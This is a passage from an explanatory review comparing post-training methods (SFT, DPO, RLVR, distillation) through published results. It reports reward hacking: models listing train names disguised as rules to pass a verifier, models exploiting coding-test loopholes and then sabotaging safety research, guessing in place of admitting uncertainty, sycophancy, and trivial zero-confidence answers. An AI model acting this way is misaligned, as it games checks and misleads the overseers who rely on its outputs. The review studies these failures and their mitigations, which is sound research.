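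The researchers detect shortcuts by running each response on a second version of the problem with the trains and cars renamed. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The table shows results for some of the models on 1,000 problems, 250 of them hard.

| Model | RLVR | Hard problems solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, hard problems | Shortcuts, all problems |
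|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | Presumed | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 | 0 |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts, because GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard problems without ever listing trains. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts either, since OLMo-3 32B was trained with it and took none. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training with a longer RLVR stage, took a few. Some responses disguised the list as a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has car 0_1, or car 10_1", which a hurried reader might accept.

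These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. Helff and colleagues therefore also trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO that differed only in the verifier. With the basic verifier, the rewards on the original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The reward on the original problems then kept rising while the reward on the renamed ones levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the basic verifier caused the shortcuts, although the experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one 7-billion-parameter model.

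### Test suites with gaps

Accepted errors did much less damage in a study of coding. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP, a public collection with about three tests per task. A second set of runs used about 105 automatically generated tests per task instead, with everything else the same. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, including how large a difference would count as harm.

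After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests had received 8.37 percentage points more reward. On new tasks graded with the larger test sets, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set.

In the main model's runs, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all of them and judged 48% to be wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. The wrong programs didn't become more common as training continued, and similar ones appeared in samples from the untrained model. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made, without teaching it to look for gaps in the tests.

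The contrast with the train puzzles fits the distinction between verifier errors that a model can exploit and those it can't. Once a model discovers that listing names passes, it can use the trick on every train puzzle. A wrong program that passes one task's three tests usually fails on other tasks. Zhang's models were also small and the runs were short, so the result doesn't rule out exploitation by more capable models.

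### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models with RL on coding tasks whose tests had loopholes. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by reasoning about harmful goals and sabotaging safety research.

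One mitigation is to close the loopholes, so that cheating is not rewarded. Another, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappears. Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread of misbehaviour in Llama-3.3-70B and found that both mitigations worked. They note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

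The mitigation may also hide some of the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models trained with inoculation prompts behaved well on standard tests but could misbehave when a prompt resembled the training prompts. Their experiments used SFT, not RLVR. RLVR may be less vulnerable, because training on the model's own responses or including written reasoning reduced the effect, though it didn't remove it.

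### Right answers that do not depend on the reasoning

The written reasoning can be irrelevant even when the answer is right. To test for this, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the model's reasoning off at each point and made it answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens of reasoning, and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, their measure of causal importance is

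$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how different two probabilities are. CIR is zero if the model gives its answer the same probability before and after the reasoning.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. The researchers removed the final answer from the text and had GPT-4o mini predict it from the reasoning, once with the question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree.

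After RLVR training on 40 kinds of puzzle, the causal importance of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's reasoning fell on 19 of them and its sufficiency fell on 17. On the puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first, with final accuracy about 5 percentage points higher on average. On the others, training with reasoning was ahead by 18 points. The written reasoning was apparently unnecessary for the first group of puzzles.

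A few demonstrations changed this. The researchers took eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures were close to zero and gave the model some SFT on reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini before RLVR. The demonstrations left out the marked final answer. The figures below are approximate values at the end of RLVR.

| Demonstrations before RLVR | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
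| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Adding either measure to the reward, without any demonstrations, raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and the improvement remained.

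Neither measure checks whether the reasoning is valid. B's faulty working could score well on both, because it leads clearly to 18. A low score means that a person can't rely on the written steps to learn how the model reached its answer, but it isn't always a fault, since a model may not need to reason about an easy question.

The same gap exists for any quality the verifier does not check. Two programs that pass the same tests get the same reward, even if one is easy to maintain and the other repeats the same block of code ten times. RLVR does not directly favor the first, so how often the model writes each kind depends largely on how it wrote code beforehand. Earlier SFT can therefore affect qualities that the verifier does not measure.

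### When guessing pays better than doubt

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a model never gains reward by admitting uncertainty. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect with maths problems that have no answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing. Ordinary RL on answerable problems reduced refusals by more than 80% in some cases. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table shows results on UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, and AMC23, a maths competition.

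| Model | Refusals on UMWP, ordinary RL | Refusals on UMWP, 10% unanswerable | AMC23 accuracy, ordinary RL | AMC23 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and they also refused more unanswerable factual questions, though the training data contained none. Accuracy fell noticeably on AMC23 but mostly by less on other tests. The loss of refusals also affects tasks outside maths. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that Yin and colleagues found models more likely to invent software tools after RL on grade-school maths, although that training involved no tools.

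The evidence is mixed on whether binary rewards make a model overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including when its answers were wrong. But *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that two models trained with RL matched their confidence to their accuracy better than versions trained only with SFT. The studies used different models and starting points, so binary rewards may not always cause overconfidence, but they don't reward a model for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

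A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount, a, for "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so it pays to answer only when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

With a = 0, the threshold is 50%. In the baker's example, the average reward would then be −0.30, and the push on D, "I am not sure", would change from −0.03 to +0.03.

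Setting the reward for abstaining too high creates the opposite problem. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied training that gives a fixed reward b for a response nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and a reward r for an answer that passes a check. They predict that a model whose answers pass with probability p will keep answering when pr > b. They trained a small Qwen model that solved 70% of grade-school maths problems, so with r = 1 the predicted threshold was b = 0.70. In this and their other settings, no run collapsed into giving the unchecked response when b was below the threshold. When b was well above it, models learned to give that response almost every time, even though they could often have earned a reward by answering.

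The same calculation applies when a model reviews code. A test can confirm that a program has a bug, but passing tests can't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models a fixed reward for calling a program correct and a different reward for providing an input that exposed a bug. When the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the fixed reward, two models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. Models raise false alarms when the reward for finding bugs is too large, but they overlook bugs when it is too small.

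Another option is to have the model state its confidence and score that too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that combining a reward for correctness with a score for calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, gave better calibration than ordinary RLVR. The correctness reward was essential because, with the calibration score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are useless even though they are perfectly calibrated.

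### The case for verifiers

Despite these gaps, a program that checks answers takes little compute to run and needs no human labels for each new response. It may also accept few wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a rule-based verifier wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. The survey describes resistance to reward hacking as a sound reason to choose rules, since accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

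Verifiers are also consistent, so developers can reproduce an error, fix it and run the check again. Most of the false rejections that Xin found in the default library configuration came from spaces and punctuation, which a few lines of code could clean up. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and could predict from them which test suites would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of those rewards. But until someone finds the error, a consistent verifier rewards the same wrong program every time.

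Formal proof checking goes furthest in closing the first gap. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid proof of the statement it receives, however persuasive the proof looks.

Even when a proof is valid, the statement it proves can be wrong. If someone translates a problem into Lean with contradictory conditions, such as a number that is both below 0 and above 5, any conclusion about that number has a valid proof. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including trivially true statements, statements that nobody could prove and loopholes in the surrounding software. People can carefully check the statement of a single famous theorem, but a training set may need thousands of translations. One system that automatically translated answers into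 Lean before proving them reached a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong.

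## What did each method add when all three trained the same model?

The Tülu 3 team applied SFT, DPO and RLVR in turn to the same models and published the scores after each stage. The scores for the largest model, Tülu 3 405B, are an early record of what each method added to the ones before it. The model itself is now mainly of historical interest, since it finished at 67.3% on MATH and Olmo 3 Think 7B, a far smaller model from a year later, scored 95.1%.

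### Tülu 3 after each stage

| Benchmark | What it measures | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | How often a judge model prefers the answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| MATH | Correct final answers to hard maths problems | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | Prompts for which the response meets every constraint that a program can check | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

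The two largest changes were on benchmarks that resemble the training signal. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 19.4 points at the DPO stage. GPT-4o had rated the responses in Tülu 3's preference pairs, and AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model to judge which answer is better, so DPO trained the model on nearly the same judgement that the benchmark uses. The MATH score rose by 7.4 points at the RLVR stage, where a verifier checked final answers to problems of the same kind.

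On IFEval, DPO added 2.6 points and RLVR only 1.0, even though a program grades the benchmark, which suggests that RLVR should help most. DPO's larger gain may come from its preference data, which included pairs in which the rejected response broke a constraint.

Lambert and colleagues also published scores for two smaller models, which show a different pattern from the 405B scores. The 405B scores alone suggest that DPO lowers maths performance and RLVR restores it. The table includes DeepMind Mathematics, a test whose scores the team did not look at during development.

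| Model and test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |

In the smaller models, DPO produced most of the gain on MATH but hardly changed the score on DeepMind Mathematics. The two tests cover different problems, so a skill might help with only one of them. Answer format may also matter, since Lambert and colleagues found that extracting answers more flexibly could raise reported MATH scores by up to 10 points, about as much as DPO added to the 8B model.

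Safety scores were lower after DPO and RLVR than after SFT in all three model sizes. For the 8B model, the average over six safety tests fell from 93.1% after SFT to 87.2% after DPO and 85.5% after RLVR. The steepest fall was on a set of jailbreak prompts, from 88.3% to 69.7% and then 62.0%. At 405B, RLVR recovered about half of the 2.2 points lost during DPO. In the later stages, the models therefore lost some of the refusals they had learned from demonstrations, although the overall average rose.

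### When more imitation made the model worse

Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which also built Tülu 3. The institute released the training data and the checkpoint from each training stage. The Think version generates long reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data had about 2.3 million examples, most generated by two strong reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a development version of the 7B model after this stage, using answers from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model, in two ways. First, they ran more SFT on the answers. Second, they ran DPO with the same answers as the preferred responses and answers from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model of the same family, as the rejected ones.

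| Model | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered all ten benchmark scores, while DPO raised seven and lowered three. Ettinger and colleagues explain this result with "delta learning", which Geng and colleagues proposed earlier in 2025. According to this idea, a preference pair's value depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two responses, and much less on how good either one is. A pair can then teach a model something even if its preferred response is no better than what the model already writes.

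In the DPO gradient, the effects of features that both responses share partly cancel, which suggests how this could work. Suppose two models of the same family answer the baker's problem in the same style, but one writes "4 × 12 = 48" and the other writes "4 × 12 = 46". SFT on the first answer trains the model to copy its wording and layout as well as its arithmetic, while DPO on the pair mostly trains the model to prefer 48 to 46. The very large gap in quality should also limit likelihood displacement, which is worst when the two responses are similar.

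The team assumed that the larger model's response in each pair was better, without comparing the two. That assumption must sometimes be wrong, because the small model gets some questions right. They filtered only the preferred responses, reasoning that even a mistaken rejected response may provide a useful contrast. The DPO stage therefore used preference pairs to convey a difference in ability between two models, not human judgments of quality.

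The experiment is good evidence that DPO can use data on which SFT fails, but it doesn't establish why. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B's answers were weaker than the demonstrations the Olmo model had already seen. But Qwen3-32B scored 13 points higher than the Olmo model, which therefore still had plenty to learn from those answers. The new demonstrations may instead have pushed the Olmo model towards an unfamiliar style and damaged its existing skills. DPO also differs from SFT in its use of a reference model and its shrinking updates, which could help explain the result. A test that varied only the quality of the rejected responses would better isolate the effect of contrasting them with the chosen ones.

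### DPO, RLVR or both

Ettinger and colleagues also compared three ways of training the 7B model after SFT: DPO alone, 1,000 steps of RLVR alone, and DPO followed by RLVR.

| Training | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
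| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

On average, DPO added 2.6 points and RLVR added 1.8. Together they added 4.0, slightly less than the 4.4 points their separate gains sum to, so most of each method's gain remained when they were combined. But DPO lowered the IFEval score by 2 points, while RLVR raised it by about 5. RLVR's gain is consistent with its training, which included some 30,000 prompts with constraints that a program checked. On coding, the model scored higher with DPO alone than with DPO followed by RLVR.

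These figures come from single runs. When Ettinger and colleagues evaluated the same models three times, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the benchmark. If these errors are independent, the average of ten benchmarks varies by only about 0.2 points, so evaluation noise probably doesn't explain the 0.8-point gap between DPO and RLVR. But that calculation excludes variation between training runs, which nobody measured here. The GPQA scores are especially uncertain because GPQA was the noisiest benchmark, and RLVR seemed to lower its score after SFT but raise it after DPO.

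Repeated evaluations during RLVR showed that the effect of the starting point varied by task. On AlpacaEval, which RLVR barely improved, the model trained with DPO kept its lead. On Omega, a maths benchmark close to the training problems, both models ended at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the model without DPO almost caught up. The team had removed easy problems from the RLVR data, and which problems are easy depends on the starting model, so they also trained the SFT model on the problems chosen for the DPO model. The results were similar.

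DPO also improved pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 32, although it made the model's responses less varied, as measured by entropy. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that it extended what the model could solve rather than just making known solutions more frequent. The dispute over whether RLVR can do this concerns results at hundreds or thousands of samples, so 32 is a modest test. The preferred responses also came from a stronger model, which could have supplied solutions that Olmo rarely or never wrote.

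On a different task, DPO mainly improved reliability. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models to solve logic problems whose reasoning a program can check. The 4B model solved 7,213 problems at least once both after SFT and after DPO, another 25 only after DPO, and 8 only after SFT. At 27B, DPO raised the share of verified correct responses by 4.6 percentage points but added only 7 newly solved problems. DPO therefore does not always increase coverage.

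The label "RLVR" is also a little too narrow for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. About 20% of the prompts were general chat, for which a language model, Qwen3-32B, graded responses on a scale from 0 to 1. The same model had written the preferred responses for DPO. We therefore can't tell from this comparison what verifiers alone would have added.

The results also depend on how long the last stage runs. The team trained the 32B Think model for 750 reinforcement learning steps, then continued to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1.

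| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench (constraints not used in training) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Longer training greatly improved maths and instruction following, but it erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2, even though the training included chat prompts with a judge. In experiments on the 7B model, reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone also lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in other tasks prevented the drop. The mixture evidently did not prevent a drop in the 32B model over the longer run.

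### How varied the answers stay

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary, which benchmark scores don't show. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, drawing 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, from grade-school maths to story writing. They removed the written reasoning and used a separate model to turn each final answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their measure of semantic diversity was the average distance between these lists.

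The Think, Instruct and RL-Zero models all started from the same base model. Think and Instruct both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Instruct's demonstrations came from more varied sources and taught it to answer directly. The RL-Zero models used only reinforcement learning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
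|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO reduced diversity only slightly in Think but substantially in Instruct, partly because Think had little left to lose after SFT. The two models still differ when the loss is measured relative to the diversity each had after SFT, since DPO removed about a tenth of it in Think and more than a third in Instruct.

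RL-Zero kept its diversity but performed worse than Think and Instruct at both math and story writing. Its six versions solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems in one attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. A judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred Think's and Instruct's more than 97% of the time. A model that training has changed less tends to keep more of its original variety, so RL-Zero's diversity partly reflects how little it had learned.

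Some diversity is lost simply because the model makes fewer errors. If a model answers the baker's problem with 18 in half its attempts and with various wrong numbers in the rest, training it to answer 18 every time makes its output more uniform without removing any correct method. To separate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct responses only. On the maths tasks, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, so the removal of wrong answers accounted for roughly two-fifths. It accounted for 62% of the loss on the coding benchmark MBPP, more than 90% on HumanEval and 17% on IFEval.

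The narrowing among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent. With 16 samples, it raised the base model's score on GSM8K by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had less room to improve, but the effect also appeared on algebra problems where RL-Zero-Math and a version of Think that had to answer without reasoning both scored about 49%. RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for that version of Think. On questions where people legitimately disagree, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity, which can't be justified as removing mistakes.

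Karouzos and colleagues argue that the training data influenced the stage at which diversity was lost more than the method did. Think, whose demonstrations came from only two teachers, lost most of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct, whose demonstrations came from several, lost more during DPO. Making Think answer without reasoning did not restore its diversity, so the format of its responses was not the cause.

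Instruct started from Think after its SFT stage, not from the base model. Its second round of SFT recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that the first had removed, so SFT reduced diversity with one dataset and increased it with another. Because Instruct had an extra stage of training, though, the figures of −62 and −38 don't compare the two datasets under equal conditions. Both routes ended at about the same level of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data can delay the loss, but that raising the final level probably requires changing the algorithms.

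*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) found a similar split between the two routes for a different behaviour. Huang and Cai gave models a short moral story with a verdict attributed to the model, then had a user object. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after an objection than after a neutral remark. From the Olmo 3 7B base model to the finished versions, this difference shrank on the Instruct route and grew on the Think route, by up to about 15 percentage points.

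Huang and Cai also tested how early in training one can predict which questions the finished model gives in on under pressure. A score of 0 means that a checkpoint's behaviour under pressure adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means that it predicts the finished model perfectly. Think scored 0.89 after SFT and 0.91 after DPO, while Instruct scored 0.53 and 0.92. As with diversity, SFT set most of the pattern in Think, while DPO did much more in Instruct. The high scores after DPO show that reinforcement learning changed the pattern very little, but they don't prove that DPO created it, since that checkpoint is also the closest to the finished model.

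### What changes along with the method

A score that rises after DPO shows what one DPO run added to one model at one point in its training. In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the stages also differed in their prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and the amount of computation. Even in the four-way comparison, DPO used 200,000 responses from a stronger model, while RLVR used none of them. DPO might have added less or more if RLVR had come first, and the published runs don't show which.

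Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the data much more tightly. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently, and built datasets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, the models trained on evenly balanced data before the final stage.

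On questions the training data covered, every path made the model more one-sided than its data. The effect was strongest for SFT alone and for paths that ended in DPO, and weakest for the path that ran SFT, then DPO, then GRPO. Swapping the last two stages made the effect strong again, even with the same data and methods. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that nearly all its rollouts choose the same option, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from.

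That explanation also means that the mildest path may not be the fairest, because a final stage that changes little will preserve any bias the model already has. Liu and colleagues found this in a second experiment, which started with models that already favoured one party. More SFT on roughly balanced data could always restore an even split, while DPO needed data that leaned clearly the other way. Some paths with GRPO could not restore an even split with any data mixture, and the path with DPO before GRPO kept the most of the original bias. This is clear evidence that a method's effect depends on the training that came before it, though the answers were single option numbers, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning.

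Changing the starting model can reverse the ranking of two methods, even when researchers tune the settings carefully. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) compared SFT and RLVR on three models, searching for the best settings for each combination and repeating the best run with five random seeds. SFT consistently scored higher on the Llama and Gemma models, and RLVR on the Qwen model.

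The length of an earlier stage can also change which method does better. *From SFT to RL* (2026) trained models to find security flaws in code and compared DPO with ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference training in one loss. ORPO did better after one pass of SFT. With five passes instead of one, DPO's main first-attempt score rose by 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5%, which put DPO ahead. Testing only one of these starting points would have led to the wrong general conclusion about which method is better.

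Results also depend on when training stops. In an image classification experiment, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* found that GRPO's score dropped sharply between steps 300 and 400, while SFT on filtered data stayed stable. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) avoids several of these problems by running reinforcement learning, SFT, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning from the same pretraining checkpoint, on the same questions, until each stops improving. SFT still uses worked solutions that direct reinforcement learning lacks, but that difference is part of what distinguishes the two signals.

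### DPO in the open models of 2026

Some recent open models still have a DPO stage, but their developers don't agree on where it belongs. *Limite 1B* (2026), a November report on a small model, describes a long stage of learning from a teacher, followed by a short DPO run and then three rounds of reinforcement learning with brief SFT stages in between. Its developers use SFT to introduce particular skills and reinforcement learning to sharpen them. They also average the parameters of several checkpoints, which makes it even harder to attribute a score to any one stage.

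Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, uses the opposite order. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) put DPO after RLVR and treat it as part of aligning the model with published principles. They used pairs from online sampling for both models and added pairs collected beforehand for the 70B model. The 8B model then had one more stage, in which it learned from its own outputs, guided by those principles.

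Ettinger and colleagues noted in 2025 that most recent projects to build reasoning models had not used preference training. A DPO stage is therefore optional. Olmo 3 is evidence for putting DPO before RLVR when the pairs contrast stronger and weaker reasoning. In its longer run, reinforcement learning erased the gain on AlpacaEval 2, which is a reason to put DPO last when the pairs express a preference about style. However, no one has yet tested both orders on a large model with the same data.

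## Can mixed or richer signals fill the gaps?

A remedy can fill a gap only if it adds information that the original signal lacked, and someone has to supply that information. The table lists four approaches.

| Gap | Remedy | New information | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT doesn't correct the model's own mistakes | On-policy distillation | A score for every token the model writes | A teacher model |
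| RLVR learns nothing when every rollout fails | Hybrid Post-Training | A worked solution to the failed problem | A person or a stronger model |
| The verifier ignores qualities that matter | Rubrics, judges and process scores | Grades for those qualities | Whoever writes the criteria, and the model that applies them |
| No program can check the answer | Verifier-free RL | The probability the model gives to a known answer | Whoever wrote the reference answer |

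### A teacher that grades the student's own work

In on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes a response, and a second model (the teacher) computes the probability that it would have given each token. Training minimises the KL divergence between the two models at every position of the student's response:

$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

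The simplest version looks only at the tokens the student wrote and gives each one its own advantage:

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

Here p_t is the probability that the student gave the token it wrote at position t, and q_t is the probability that the teacher gives the same token.

Suppose the student writes "4 × 12 = 46". It gave "46" a probability of 0.60, while the teacher gives it 0.01, so that token's advantage is log(0.01/0.60), or −4.1. The student continues with "46 − 30 = 16", and both models give "16" a probability of about 0.95, so its advantage is close to zero. The penalty therefore falls on the multiplication error and not on the final answer, which follows correctly from it. RLVR would have given every token in the response the same negative advantage.

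Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows this pattern in a real response. A small Qwen model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher, a much larger Qwen model, penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer.

The method can also take little compute. The Qwen3 Technical Report compares it with RL, starting both from a model already trained with SFT on a teacher's responses.

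| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with Qwen3-8B-Base, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation.

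These savings depend on having a teacher that already has the skill. In another experiment, the lab trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result back into the starting model in fewer than 10. The lab argues that RL spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, which distillation only has to copy. On-policy distillation therefore takes little compute to pass on what RL has found, but the search still has to be done first.

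### A better teacher can teach nothing

A teacher with higher scores doesn't always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers on R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Distilling from JustRL-1.5B, an RL-trained version of the same model, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Distilling from R1-Distill-7B, a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, produced no improvement.

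Li and colleagues then made JustRL the student and R1-Distill-7B the teacher. JustRL lost its gains from RL, although the teacher's scores were slightly higher than its own. The loss measures only how closely the student resembles the teacher, not whether its answers are correct, so training can erase a skill the student already has. They conclude that the teacher needs a reasoning style similar to the student's and some ability that the student's earlier training didn't provide.

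The teacher's scores are also probably least reliable late in a long response, where the student's errors have had the most time to accumulate. The researchers cut off long student solutions at different points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher improved accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 after 16,000. SFT on the teacher's responses before distillation helped when the two models reasoned differently, so demonstrations are still useful.

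### Merging specialists in the open models of 2026

Several developers of large open models now use on-policy distillation to combine skills. They train a separate specialist for each field, then have one student learn from all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a student with more than ten such teachers, each trained with SFT and RL. It reports that this avoids the performance losses that often come from averaging the specialists' parameters or running RL on every field at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with twelve teachers and cites exposure bias as the reason for not running SFT on their responses instead. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven specialists and switched off the verifiers at this stage, so the student learned only from its teachers.

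A merged model can match its teachers on the training tasks and still lose ability elsewhere. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used RL to make maths specialists from Qwen3-8B, then distilled each one into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. On two easier maths tests, the students reached 97.1% of their teachers' average score. On three harder competitions, the students scored 8.6 points below the original Qwen3-8B, and the teachers scored 11.4 points below it.

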